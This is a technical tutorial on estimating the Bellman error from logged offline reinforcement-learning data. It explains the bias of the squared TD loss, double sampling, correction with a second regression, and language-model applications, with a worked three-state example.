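# Estimating Bellman error from offline data by squared-loss regression

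## Value functions, logged data and the Bellman error

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. At each step, a program observes a situation, takes an action and receives a numerical reward, and the situation changes. The goal is to collect as much reward as possible over time. Many of the field's best-known successes came in simulators, where a program could try an action millions of times and see what happened.

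In offline reinforcement learning, the learner has a fixed log of past decisions and their outcomes and cannot add to it. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, cite adaptive clinical trials, recommendation systems and online education as areas where this is the realistic setting. The environment in these areas includes patients, customers or students. They are hard to simulate accurately, and a bad experiment has consequences for them.

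Many methods in this area rely on value functions, which predict how much reward will follow an action. Different algorithms, network sizes and tuning parameters can produce dozens of candidate value functions from one log, and someone has to choose among them. A standard criterion is the Bellman error, the average squared amount by which a candidate violates an equation that the true value function satisfies exactly.

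### Markov decision processes and Q-functions

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward and a probability distribution over next states for each state and action, and a discount factor $\gamma$, with $0 \le \gamma < 1$. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action. A reward $t$ steps away is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, so at $\gamma = 0.9$ a reward of 1 ten steps away counts as about 0.35. Agarwal, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with navigation on a grid. The reward is 1 on reaching a goal and 0 before that, so a position $d$ steps from the goal has value $\gamma^d$, and the best behaviour is to take the shortest path.

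A policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. Its Q-function is the expected discounted reward after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ from then on:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots \mid s_0 = s,\ a_0 = a,\ \text{then } \pi \,\right].$$

The first action need not be one that $\pi$ would choose, so the Q-function is useful for comparing actions. Agarwal and colleagues also prove that in an MDP, a single deterministic policy does best from every starting state. Its Q-function is $Q^*$, and anyone who has $Q^*$ can act optimally by picking the action with the largest value in each state.

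If rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, their discounted sums lie between 0 and $V = R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, so it makes sense to restrict candidate functions to the same range.

Importance sampling scores a policy directly from the log, without a value function, by giving more weight to the logged trajectories that the policy would have been likely to produce. It is unbiased, but the weights multiply from step to step. Jiang and Xie describe a process with one state and two actions, where the logged actions were chosen at random. A policy that always takes the same action matches only about one in a million logged trajectories of 20 steps. Yet the problem is trivial, since half of all logged steps show exactly what that action does. Value functions make use of the fact that all these trajectories pass through the same state, while importance sampling does not.

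### A process with three states

A very small process is enough to check most of the formulas by hand. The start state $s$ has one action, which gives reward 0 and leads to state $L$ or $R$ with probability 1/2 each. The process then ends, with reward 0 from $L$ and reward 1 from $R$. The discount factor is 0.9. Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018) uses a process of the same shape, without discounting, in its "A-split" example.

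Every state has a single action, so a function can be written as a triple of its values at $s$, $L$ and $R$. The true value is 0 at $L$, 1 at $R$, and $0.9 \times (0.5 \times 0 + 0.5 \times 1) = 0.45$ at $s$. The true Q-function is therefore $(0.45, 0, 1)$, and $Q^\pi = Q^*$ because only one policy is possible.

### The Bellman operators

The calculation for $s$ did not add up an infinite series. It took the immediate reward and added the discounted value of the next state, and that recursion works in any MDP. For a fixed policy it defines an operator, a map from functions to functions:

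$$(T^\pi f)(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r + \gamma f(s',\pi) \mid s,a \,\right],$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $f(s',\pi)$ is the average of $f(s',a')$ over the actions $a'$ that $\pi$ takes there. Chen and Jiang (2019), in *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, work with the version for the optimal policy, which has a maximum in place of the average:

$$(T f)(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} f(s',a') \mid s,a \,\right].$$

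People use the fixed-policy operator to evaluate a given policy, and the operator with the maximum to look for a better one. The distinction doesn't matter for most of the statistics, so $T$ commonly denotes either operator and $f(s')$ denotes either the average or the maximum, with $f(s') = 0$ once the process has ended.

The true Q-function is a fixed point, with $Q^\pi = T^\pi Q^\pi$ and $Q^* = TQ^*$. It is the only one, because applying $T$ to two different functions shrinks the largest gap between them to at most $\gamma$ times its original size, while two distinct fixed points would keep their gap unchanged. So a function that equals its own image under $T$ must be the true Q-function. This condition involves only single steps, which a log contains, rather than rewards over an unlimited future.

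### Logged transitions

The log is a list of $n$ transitions $(s,a,r,s')$. In the usual statistical model, each pair $(s,a)$ is drawn independently from a distribution $\mu$, and the environment then returns a reward $r$ and one next state $s'$. The distribution $\mu$ reflects the policy, or mixture of policies, that collected the data. The learner may not know $\mu$, but Chen and Jiang point out that most algorithms don't use it.

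Independence is an idealisation, because real logs consist of trajectories, in which the next state of one row is the current state of the following row. Jiang and Xie assume independent transitions as a standard simplification. In *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments*, van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus (2026) allow validation data from one long run, which is closer to practice, provided the run is stationary, meaning that the distribution of state-action pairs stays the same over time. Dependence between rows affects how fast averages converge, but it doesn't change the definitions of the quantities to be estimated.

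Distances between functions use $\mu$ as the weighting:

$$\|g\|_\mu^2 = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mu}\left[\, g(s,a)^2 \,\right].$$

In the three-state process, let $\mu$ put weight 0.6 on $s$ and 0.2 each on $L$ and $R$. A triple $(x,y,z)$ then has squared norm $0.6x^2 + 0.2y^2 + 0.2z^2$. Complete runs from $s$ would give weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, so this log slightly over-represents the start, which the model allows. A discrepancy counts more in the norm where the log has more rows, and not at all where $\mu$ is zero.

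### What squared-loss regression estimates

Regression is the task of predicting a number $Y$ from an input $X$. Write $m(x)$ for the conditional mean, the average of $Y$ among cases with $X = x$. For any predictor $h$,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(Y-h(X))^2\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[(m(X)-h(X))^2\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[(Y-m(X))^2\right].$$

We can split the expected squared loss by writing $Y - h$ as $(Y - m) + (m - h)$, squaring it and taking the expectation. The cross term vanishes because, given $X$, $m - h$ is constant and $Y - m$ has mean zero. This leaves $\mathbb{E}[(m-h)^2]$, the excess risk of $h$, which a better predictor could remove, and $\mathbb{E}[(Y-m)^2]$, the irreducible noise, which is the lowest expected squared loss any function of $X$ can achieve.

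The conditional mean $m$ is therefore the best predictor under squared loss, and the loss of $h$ exceeds the smallest attainable loss by exactly the mean squared distance from $h$ to $m$.

For a fixed function $f$, the regression predicts the target $r + \gamma f(s')$ from the input $(s,a)$. The conditional mean of that target is $(Tf)(s,a)$ by the definition of $T$. Jamieson's university lecture slides, *Fitted Q-Iteration*, use this identity to reduce reinforcement learning to a series of ordinary regressions. With unlimited data and no restriction on the predictor, least squares on these targets would return $Tf$ without requiring the transition probabilities. With a restricted class of predictors, it can return $Tf$ only if the class contains $Tf$, a requirement called completeness.

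The three-state process gives an example of this split, with targets built from the true Q-function. At $s$ the target is 0 after a move to $L$ and 0.9 after a move to $R$, with mean 0.45. Predicting 0.45 gives an average squared loss of 0.2025, all of it noise. Predicting 0.6 gives $0.5 \times 0.36 + 0.5 \times 0.09 = 0.225$. The extra 0.0225 is the squared distance between 0.6 and the mean, $0.15^2$.

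Wang, Kallus and Sun (2024) show in *The Central Role of the Loss Function in Reinforcement Learning* that replacing squared loss with binary cross-entropy, a loss more familiar from classification, can lead to better decisions. When the best policy incurs almost no cost, the guarantee on the learned policy is of order $1/n$ with cross-entropy, compared with $1/\sqrt{n}$ with squared loss. The conditional mean minimises both losses. The excess risk of squared loss equals the squared distance to that mean, whereas the excess risk of cross-entropy only bounds it, so squared loss is the natural choice for estimating the squared distance.

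### The Bellman error

For a candidate $f$, the function $f - Tf$ is the Bellman residual. It is positive where $f$ is higher than the reward and next-state values imply, and negative where $f$ is lower. The Bellman error is its mean square over the data distribution:

$$\mathcal{E}(f) = \|f - Tf\|_\mu^2 = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mu}\left[\left(f(s,a) - (Tf)(s,a)\right)^2\right].$$

Some authors, including Jiang and Xie, also call the residual function itself the Bellman error. In regression terms, $\mathcal{E}(f)$ is the excess risk of $f$ as a predictor of the targets built from $f$.

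Take the candidate $f = (0.45, 0.5, 0.5)$. It has the right value at the start but makes no distinction between the good outcome and the bad one. Applying $T$ gives $0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.45$ at $s$, and the plain rewards, 0 and 1, at $L$ and $R$. The residual is $(0, 0.5, -0.5)$, and

$$\mathcal{E}(f) = 0.6 \times 0 + 0.2 \times 0.25 + 0.2 \times 0.25 = 0.1.$$

The true Q-function has Bellman error 0.

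The residual is a local check, so a wrong value may not produce a residual at the state where it occurs. The triple $(0.9, 1, 1)$ has double the true value at $s$ but no residual there, because its value at $s$ is consistent with its wrong value at $L$. The violation appears only at $L$. Inferring accurate values from a small Bellman error therefore requires a further argument about which states the data cover. Chen and Jiang note that if $\mu$ gives positive weight to every state and action, $\mathcal{E}(f) = 0$ forces $f = Q^*$. Without that condition, the conclusion can fail. If the log had contained no rows from $R$, the function $(0,0,0)$ would have had zero error despite being wrong at both $s$ and $R$.

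### Why estimate it

In ordinary supervised learning, it is easy to check a finished model by counting its mistakes on held-out labelled examples. Jiang and Xie quote a standard bound, under which the error rate on $n$ held-out examples is within $\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/(2n)}$ of the true rate with probability at least $1-\delta$. For 10,000 examples and 95 per cent confidence, this margin is about 1.4 percentage points.

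Value functions can't be checked this way, because no row of the log contains $Q^\pi(s,a)$ or even a noisy measurement of it. Each row has one reward and one next state, and the later rewards in the trajectory came from the policy that collected the data, which is usually not the policy being studied. Held-out transitions therefore don't directly show how wrong a fitted Q-function is, which is the problem van der Laan and colleagues start from. The Bellman error can be used as a substitute because it is zero for the true Q-function, which therefore attains the minimum in any set of candidates that contains it.

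With a reliable estimate of $\mathcal{E}(f)$, an analyst could choose among networks of different sizes. The analyst could also reject every candidate whose error is too large for it to be the true value function, and keep the rest as possibilities. If the data cover the relevant states, an upper bound on $\mathcal{E}(f)$ could certify that a policy's predicted return is roughly right. The analyst could do all of this without trying the policy on patients.

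Jiang and Xie consider the simplest form of the selection problem: given two functions, one of which is exactly $Q^\pi$, find out which. In the three-state process, the two might be $(0.45, 0, 1)$ and $(0.45, 0.5, 0.5)$. If we know the transition probabilities, we can compute their Bellman errors, 0 and 0.1, and choose the function with zero error. A learner with only the log cannot compute $Tf$, but it can compute the temporal-difference error, or TD error, $f(s,a) - r - \gamma f(s')$, for each row. The conditional mean of the TD error is the residual, so averages of the TD error are unbiased for averages of the residual. However, the squared TD error also includes the noise in the target, and the amount of noise depends on $f$.

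## Why the squared TD loss is a biased estimate

The obvious way to estimate the Bellman error from a log is to square the TD error of each row and take the average:

$$\hat L(f;f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(f(s_i,a_i) - r_i - \gamma f(s_i')\right)^2.$$

This is the squared TD loss. The candidate appears twice in the notation because the first $f$ makes the prediction and the second builds the target. As the log grows, the average converges to its expectation, $L(f;f)$, which is larger than $\mathcal{E}(f)$ whenever the targets are noisy, so more data doesn't remove the bias.

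### The decomposition

Since $\mathcal{E}(f)$ is the excess risk of $f$ on its own targets, the expected loss exceeds it by exactly the noise in those targets:

$$L(f;f) = \mathcal{E}(f) + \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mu}\left[\operatorname{Var}\left(r + \gamma f(s') \mid s,a\right)\right].$$

If the state and action determine the reward, only the next state is random, and the second term simplifies:

$$L(f;f) = \mathcal{E}(f) + \gamma^2\, \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mu}\left[\operatorname{Var}\left(f(s') \mid s,a\right)\right].$$

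Chen and Jiang give the decomposition in this form. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) proves it for a "soft" Bellman operator, which replaces the maximum over next actions with a smooth approximation, the logarithm of a sum of exponentials.

If the reward is random, the bias also includes the reward's variance, which is the same for every candidate $f$, and $2\gamma$ times the covariance between the reward and $f(s')$, which depends on $f$.

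Both terms are non-negative, so the squared TD loss is an upper bound on the Bellman error. If a candidate's loss is close to zero, its Bellman error must be too. A large loss does not imply a large Bellman error, because even the true Q-function, which has zero Bellman error, can have a large loss.

### Why the noise matters here and not in ordinary regression

Jiang and Xie explain why noise is a problem for the squared TD loss but not for ordinary regression. In ordinary regression, the labels are fixed before anyone proposes a predictor, so the noise adds the same constant to every predictor's squared loss. We can therefore find the best predictor without knowing that constant.

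When we regress on targets $r + \gamma f(s')$ with $f$ held fixed, we can compare two predictors $g_1$ and $g_2$ by their losses because the noise in the targets cancels. But if we compare $f_1$ and $f_2$, each on its own targets, the two sets of targets have different amounts of noise. The difference in loss is then the difference in Bellman error plus the difference in noise, and the difference in noise can be larger.

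The noise is small when $f$ gives similar values to all the states that can follow a given state and action. Minimising the squared TD loss therefore biases $f$ towards similar values for those states, even when some are better than others.

### The calculation in the three-state process

In the three-state process, the candidates $(0.45,\ x,\ 1-x)$ have value $x$ at $L$ and $1-x$ at $R$. The true function has $x = 0$. Setting $x = 0.5$ gives the earlier candidate, which assigns both outcomes the same value.

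For every $x$, the average next value from $s$ is 0.5, so $(Tf)(s) = 0.45$ and there is no residual at $s$. The residuals at $L$ and $R$ are $x$ and $-x$. With weights of 0.2 on each,

$$\mathcal{E}(f) = 0.2x^2 + 0.2x^2 = 0.4x^2.$$

Only the rows from $s$ have noisy targets. The target there is $0.9x$ or $0.9(1-x)$ with equal probability, and each is $0.9\,|0.5 - x|$ away from the mean. The variance is $0.81(0.5-x)^2$, and the weight of 0.6 on $s$ turns this into $0.486(0.5-x)^2$. With infinite data, the squared TD loss is

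$$L(f;f) = 0.486\,(0.5-x)^2 + 0.4\,x^2.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $x = 0.243/0.886 \approx 0.274$.

| Candidate | Bellman error | Noise | Squared TD loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x = 0$ (the truth) | 0 | 0.1215 | 0.1215 |
| $x \approx 0.274$ (the minimiser) | 0.030 | 0.025 | 0.055 |
| $x = 0.5$ (no distinction) | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |

The true value function, $(0.45, 0, 1)$, has more than twice the squared TD loss of the minimiser. Its loss is also higher than that of the candidate with $x = 0.5$, $(0.45, 0.5, 0.5)$, so an analyst choosing between the two by this loss would choose the wrong one, however long the log.

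Kang points out that the bias generally has a nonzero gradient at the true Q-function. Here the slope of the loss at $x = 0$ is $-0.486$, so gradient descent starting at the right answer would immediately move away from it.

The minimiser of the squared TD loss also depends on the mix of rows in the log. If the rows were weighted as in complete runs from $s$ (0.5, 0.25 and 0.25), the minimiser would be about 0.224. The Bellman error has its minimum at $x = 0$ under either weighting.

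### Two independent next states

Baird (1995), in *Residual Algorithms*, proposed a remedy that people now call double sampling. From the same state and action, draw two independent next states, $s'$ and $\tilde s'$, and two rewards if the reward is random. This gives two TD errors,

$$D = f(s,a) - r - \gamma f(s'), \qquad \tilde D = f(s,a) - \tilde r - \gamma f(\tilde s').$$

Instead of squaring one of them, multiply the two. Given $(s,a)$, they are independent and have the same mean, which is the Bellman residual. The expectation of a product of independent variables is the product of their expectations, so

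$$\mathbb{E}\left[D\tilde D \mid s,a\right] = \left(f(s,a) - (Tf)(s,a)\right)^2,$$

and averaging over $\mu$ gives exactly $\mathcal{E}(f)$. The square $D^2$ fails because a variable isn't independent of itself.

In the three-state process, the true function's TD error at $s$ is $0.45$ after a move to $L$ and $-0.45$ after a move to $R$, so its square is always $0.2025$. The product of the TD errors from two independent draws of the next state is $0.2025$ when the draws agree and $-0.2025$ when they differ. Each happens half the time, so the products average to zero. A single product or the average of a small sample can be negative, although the squared Bellman error it estimates cannot.

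*Risk Bounds and Rademacher Complexity in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Duan, Jin and Li, 2021) uses a slightly different formula. It subtracts $\tfrac12(f(s') - f(\tilde s'))^2$, an unbiased estimate of the variance from two draws, from the squared TD loss. There is no $\gamma^2$ because the paper works without discounting. Averaging the formula over the two orders of the draws gives the product $D\tilde D$.

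They then ask how well a learner does by simply minimising this loss over the candidate class. Their setting has a finite horizon of $H$ steps, with $n$ double samples and a separate class $F_h$ for each step, and $\mathcal{E}$ is the average of the squared Bellman errors over the steps. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the minimiser $\hat f$ satisfies

$$\mathcal{E}(\hat f) \le \min_{f\in F}\mathcal{E}(f) + cH^2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}} + c\sum_{h=1}^{H}\left(\mathcal{R}_n(F_h) + \mathcal{R}_n(\max F_{h+1})\right),$$

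where $c$ is a constant and $\max F_{h+1}$ is the set of functions $\max_{a} f(\cdot,a)$ for $f$ in $F_{h+1}$. The symbol $\mathcal{R}_n$ stands for Rademacher complexity, which measures how closely some function in a class can match $n$ random plus and minus signs. A class that can match pure noise can also overfit. For a finite class of $N$ functions, the complexity is at most about $2H\sqrt{\ln N/n}$, so the whole excess over the best candidate is of order $H^2\sqrt{\ln(N/\delta)/n}$.

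The theorem holds for any data distribution, even if the class does not contain the true Q-function, and it requires only that the process have bounded rewards. Ordinary supervised learning has the same kind of guarantee. But the guarantee is relative, so if every candidate has a large Bellman error, the selected one will too.

### Why a log rarely contains them

A double sample requires a simulator, or a system that someone can return to its previous state. A doctor can't treat the same patient twice from exactly the same condition and record both outcomes. When states are images or medical histories, offline data almost never include two next states for the same state and action. Kang's claim that offline data never include them is too strong for small problems. In the three-state process, a reasonably long log has many rows from $s$, and an analyst can pair them up.

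How often states repeat matters a great deal. Duan and colleagues prove that with single samples, no algorithm can match their double-sample guarantee. For any number of states $S$, there is a process with one action and a class of two functions on which the expected excess Bellman error is at least of order $\min\{1, \sqrt{S}/n\}$. Pairing samples that share a state gives an error of similar order. Among $n$ draws from $S$ equally likely states, about $n^2/(2S)$ pairs match, and an average over that many pairs has an error of order $\sqrt{S}/n$. When $S$ is extremely large, a log of realistic size has no matching pairs.

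A learned model of the environment can generate any number of next states. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026), which fits a transition model to given Q-values, draws both samples from the model and describes the extra computation as one more forward pass. The product is then an unbiased estimate of the Bellman error under the model's transitions. It helps in judging a value function in the real environment only to the extent that the model is accurate.

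### Sutton and Barto's example

Sutton and Barto make a more radical claim in their textbook, that the Bellman error is "not learnable" from data at all. As Chen and Jiang describe the argument, two small processes produce data that look identical to the learner, but the same value function has a different Bellman error in each. The learner therefore couldn't determine the Bellman error from any amount of such data.

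The learner in the example observes the actions and rewards in the log, but it sees each state only through the values that the candidate functions assign there. Chen and Jiang call these values the state's value profile. Two states "look identical" to the learner if they have the same profile. This restriction is relevant in practice because many popular algorithms, including fitted Q-iteration, use states only through their value profiles.

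The three-state process can produce the same effect. Suppose every candidate gives $L$ and $R$ the same value, so the learner can't tell them apart. In a second process, $s$ always leads to a single state $M$, which has the combined weight of $L$ and $R$, 0.4, and a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability. The logs from the two processes have the same rows from $s$, and in the remaining rows of each log, half the rewards are 0 and half are 1.

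The candidate with value 0.45 at $s$ and 0.5 elsewhere has a squared TD loss of 0.1 in both processes. In the second process, the candidate is the true value function, so its Bellman error is 0 and the loss is all noise. In the original process, the reward is always 0 at $L$ and always 1 at $R$, so the loss is all Bellman error. The learner can measure the sum of the two terms, but can't separate them without knowing whether the data come from one state with random rewards or two states with deterministic rewards.

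An analyst with an ordinary log has the state labels. A regression that takes the state as input can predict a reward of 0 at $L$ and 1 at $R$, so its remaining error is the noise. A second regression can therefore correct the loss in cases where Sutton and Barto's learner cannot.

Chen and Jiang point out that the example is also limited because its candidate class doesn't contain the true value function. They show that any such example must have this limit when the process is small and the data cover every state and action evenly. If the class contains $Q^*$, two states with the same profile must have the same optimal values, so treating them as one state doesn't harm the search for a good policy. In the three-state process, adding the true function $(0.45, 0, 1)$ to the class would give $L$ and $R$ different profiles and remove the ambiguity.

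### Deterministic transitions and language models

The bias vanishes when the state and action determine both the reward and the next state. The target in each row then equals $(Tf)(s,a)$ and has no variance given the state and action, so the squared TD loss is an unbiased estimate of the Bellman error without a second sample or a second regression.

Text generation by a language model has deterministic transitions. The state is the prompt plus the tokens (words or pieces of words) written so far, the action is the next token, and the next state is the old text with that token added. The model chooses tokens at random, but that randomness is in the policy. Once it has chosen a token, there is only one possible next state. If a program checks the final answer, the reward is deterministic as well.

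Several recent papers exploit this. *Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trains models to solve mathematics problems and uses the model's logits, the raw scores from which it computes token probabilities, as Q-values. The objective is the reward minus a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. This objective has a soft Bellman operator, so the value $v(s)$ of a state is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of its logits.

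The remaining difficulty is that the reward arrives only at the end of a response. Yuan and colleagues therefore add up the residuals over all the tokens and square the total. The values of intermediate states cancel, and the loss for a response with total reward $r$ becomes

$$\left(v(s_1) - \frac{r}{\beta} + \sum_{h}\ln\frac{\pi(a_h\mid s_h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_h\mid s_h)}\right)^2.$$

This is zero on every possible response for the optimal function. A response must become more likely than under the reference model if its reward is higher than the starting value implies, and less likely if its reward is lower.

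They also prove a guarantee for a fixed log of $n$ independent responses from any policy. Apart from optimisation error, the shortfall in the regularised objective is of order $\sqrt{C H^3 d/n}$, where $H$ is the response length, $d$ measures the size of the parameter space and $C$ measures how well the log covers the states that the candidate policies visit. The theorem assumes realizability and some technical conditions, but not completeness, because there is no noise to remove. Coverage is still demanding, because a state is the whole text so far. Covering the last states therefore means covering entire responses, and $C$ can be enormous if the log came from a very different model.

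The experiments compare the method, TBRM, with two standard policy-based algorithms: PPO, which trains a separate value network, and GRPO, which compares several responses to the same prompt. The base models are two versions of Qwen2.5-Math, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. These are the average scores over six mathematics benchmarks, in per cent:

| Method | Responses per prompt | 1.5B model | 7B model |
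|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | – | 23.8 | 25.8 |
| PPO | 1 | 32.9 | 41.9 |
| TBRM | 1 | 33.8 | 42.9 |
| GRPO | 4 | 34.6 | 44.1 |
| TBRM | 4 | 35.3 | 45.4 |

TBRM's gains over the matching baseline are around one percentage point and aren't uniform. On the AIME 2024 competition problems, the 7B model scored 24.1 per cent with single-response TBRM and 25.4 per cent with PPO. The savings in memory and time are clearer, since TBRM with one response per prompt used a third less GPU memory than PPO and ran 1.3 times as fast. Yuan and colleagues generated fresh responses throughout training, so these results show that minimising Bellman residuals can work in a deterministic setting, but they don't show how well it works with a fixed log.

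In *ShiQ*, Clavier, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2025) designed a related loss for learning from existing responses. They noticed that when logits are used as Q-values, adding a constant to all the logits in a state changes the Bellman residual but not the token probabilities. Even with no reward, a model that starts as a copy of the reference would have a positive loss, and training would change it needlessly. They fix this by measuring logits and values relative to those of the reference model, which makes the initial loss zero in that case. They report that the method is effective on single-turn and multi-turn tasks.

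Removing the bias doesn't guarantee stable training. Li (2026), in *Bellman-Consistent Trajectory RL for LLM Arithmetic Reasoning*, applied TBRM to a small Qwen model on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. The plain loss oscillated with no clear downward trend. Li then adjusted each response's residual by subtracting the average residual of the other responses to the same prompt, and mixed the resulting loss with the original one. The loss fell steadily, and the best accuracy during training rose from 61 to 73 per cent. The share of puzzles solved in at least one of 16 attempts rose from 74 to 84 per cent, but the share solved in a single attempt fell from 55 to 46 per cent.

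The trajectory-level loss avoids the double-sampling problem because the transitions are deterministic, as Yuan and colleagues explain in their derivation. Li credits the loss itself, but adding up residuals before squaring them would not remove the noise from random next states. In a conversation with several turns, the next state may include a user's reply or the output of an unpredictable tool. The same text can then lead to different continuations, and the variance term returns.

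## Removing the noise with a second regression

The noise that inflates the squared TD loss equals the smallest expected loss that any function of $(s,a)$ can achieve on the same targets. We can therefore fit a second function to those targets, use its loss as an estimate of the noise, and subtract that estimate from the TD loss. This requires only one next state per row, so it works with an ordinary log.

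### The estimator step by step

The calculation for a candidate $f$ and a helper class $G$ has four steps:

1. For each row of the log, build the target $y_i = r_i + \gamma f(s_i')$. The targets don't change after this.
2. Compute the loss of $f$ on these targets, which is the squared TD loss $\hat L(f;f)$.
3. Fit the functions in $G$ to the same targets, and record the smallest loss that any of them achieves, where $\hat L(g;f) = \frac1n\sum_i (g(s_i,a_i)-y_i)^2$.
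4. Subtract the smallest loss from the squared TD loss.

The result is the estimated Bellman error:

$$\hat{\mathcal{E}}(f) = \hat L(f;f) - \min_{g\in G}\hat L(g;f).$$

With an unlimited log, the losses of $f$ and of any fixed $g$ include the same noise, because the targets are the same. The noise cancels in the difference:

$$L(f;f) - L(g;f) = \mathcal{E}(f) - \|g - Tf\|_\mu^2.$$

If $G$ contains $Tf$, the last term is zero for the best $g$, and the subtraction leaves $\mathcal{E}(f)$. If $G$ doesn't contain $Tf$, the estimate is too small by the squared distance from $Tf$ to the nearest function in $G$. Theorems about this estimator therefore usually assume completeness.

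The method comes from Antos, Szepesvári and Munos (2008), in *Learning near-optimal policies with Bellman-residual minimization based fitted policy iteration*. They had in mind industrial control, where engineers record a system running under its existing controller and then design a better one in the laboratory. Double sampling was unrealistic in that setting. They also considered treating rows with nearby states as repeated samples, but that requires a definition of "nearby". Instead, they introduced an auxiliary function $h$, which plays the role of $g$, and subtracted its loss. This is called modified Bellman residual minimisation. Chen and Jiang later gave a simpler analysis for finite classes, with a better dependence on the sample size.

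Antos and colleagues prove that for any fixed $f$ and $h$, the difference between the two empirical losses is an unbiased estimate of $\|f-Tf\|_\mu^2 - \|h-Tf\|_\mu^2$. This result doesn't cover step 3, where we fit $g$ to the same rows we use to measure its loss, so that loss tends to be a little smaller than the noise. If $G$ contains $Tf$, the estimated Bellman error is then a little too large on average. Fitting $g$ on one part of the log and computing both losses on another part avoids this, but any error in the fitted $g$ then makes the estimate too small on average.

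### Ten rows by hand

In the three-state process, the candidates $(0.45,\ x,\ 1-x)$ all have the same image under $T$, namely $(0.45, 0, 1)$. With unlimited data, the best helper is therefore $(0.45, 0, 1)$ for every candidate, and its loss is the noise, $0.486(0.5-x)^2$. Subtracting gives

$$\left[0.486\,(0.5-x)^2 + 0.4\,x^2\right] - 0.486\,(0.5-x)^2 = 0.4\,x^2.$$

This is smallest at the true value, $x = 0$, where the slope is now zero. The squared TD loss had its minimum at $x \approx 0.274$.

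A real log is finite, and its outcomes may be unrepresentative. Suppose the log has ten rows. Six start from $s$, of which four lead to $L$ and two to $R$, and two rows start from each of $L$ and $R$. Let $G$ contain every function of the state with values between 0 and 1. Then the best helper predicts the average target in each state.

For the true function, the targets at $s$ are 0 four times and 0.9 twice. They average 0.3, although the correct mean is 0.45. The helper predicts 0.3 and has a total squared loss of $4 \times 0.09 + 2 \times 0.36 = 1.08$ over the ten rows. The true function predicts 0.45 and is off by 0.45 on each of the six rows at $s$, for a total squared loss of 1.215. For the candidate $(0.45, 0.5, 0.5)$, all the targets at $s$ are 0.45, so its only losses come from $L$ and $R$, where the helper predicts perfectly.

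| Candidate | Squared TD loss | Smallest helper loss | Estimated Bellman error |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(0.45, 0, 1)$, the truth | 0.1215 | 0.1080 | 0.0135 |
| $(0.45, 0.5, 0.5)$ | 0.1000 | 0 | 0.1000 |

Minimizing the squared TD loss on these ten rows selects the wrong function, while minimizing the corrected estimate selects the right one. The 0.0135 comes from overfitting, because the helper fit the chance excess of moves to $L$. For the true function, this overfitting averages about $0.2025/n$, which is 0.002 for a log of 100 rows.

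A smaller helper class would have overfitted less. If $G$ contained only the functions $(0.45,\ x,\ 1-x)$, every helper would predict 0.45 at $s$, and the estimate for the true function would be exactly zero on this log. So the helper class should be large enough to contain $Tf$, but making it larger than that increases the risk of overfitting.

### Minimising over the candidates

To learn a value function rather than check one, we minimise $\hat{\mathcal{E}}(f)$ over the candidate class $F$. Subtracting the smallest loss is the same as taking the largest difference, which gives a min-max problem:

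$$\min_{f\in F}\ \max_{g\in G}\ \left\{\hat L(f;f) - \hat L(g;f)\right\}.$$

For each $f$, the inner step finds the function in $G$ with the lowest squared loss on the targets built from $f$. The outer step picks the $f$ whose own loss on its targets exceeds that minimum by the least.

If $G$ contains $f$, the margin is never negative, because choosing $g = f$ gives a difference of zero. If $G$ does not contain $f$, the estimate can be negative, even though the Bellman error can't.

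A common choice is $G = F$, which requires only one class. Xie, Cheng and colleagues (2021) define the estimate this way in *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning* and keep every candidate whose estimate falls below a threshold. Duan and colleagues explain why a separate helper class can be preferable. Their setting has one class of candidates per time step. If $G = F$, adding a function to the class for step $h$ means adding an approximation of its image under $T$ to the class for step $h-1$, then an approximation of that function's image to the class for step $h-2$, and so on back to the first step, so the classes can become extremely large. A separate helper class only has to contain the images of the candidates, not the images of those images.

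### The dual form

There is another way to get the conditional expectation out of the square. For any number $x$,

$$x^2 = \max_{\nu}\,(2\nu x - \nu^2),$$

with the maximum at $\nu = x$. Let $x$ be the Bellman residual at $(s,a)$, and let $\nu$ be a function of $(s,a)$. The residual now appears only to the first power, so the TD error of a single row can replace it without bias:

$$\mathcal{E}(f) = \max_{\nu}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\,2\nu(s,a)\left(f(s,a) - r - \gamma f(s')\right) - \nu(s,a)^2\,\right].$$

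*SBEED* (Dai, Shaw and colleagues, 2017) uses this identity with a soft Bellman operator to learn a value function and a policy together. The best $\nu$ is the residual $f - Tf$, so the second class must contain this residual for each candidate $f$.

The dual form looks quite different from the subtraction form, but the two are the same formula in different variables. Write $y$ for the target and substitute $\nu = f - g$:

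$$2(f-g)(f-y) - (f-g)^2 = (f-g)(f+g-2y) = (f-y)^2 - (g-y)^2.$$

This holds exactly for every row. Jiang and Xie note that it is easy to convert one assumption into the other. If $G$ contains $Tf$, the differences $f - g$ include the residual, and subtracting the residual from $f$ gives $Tf$.

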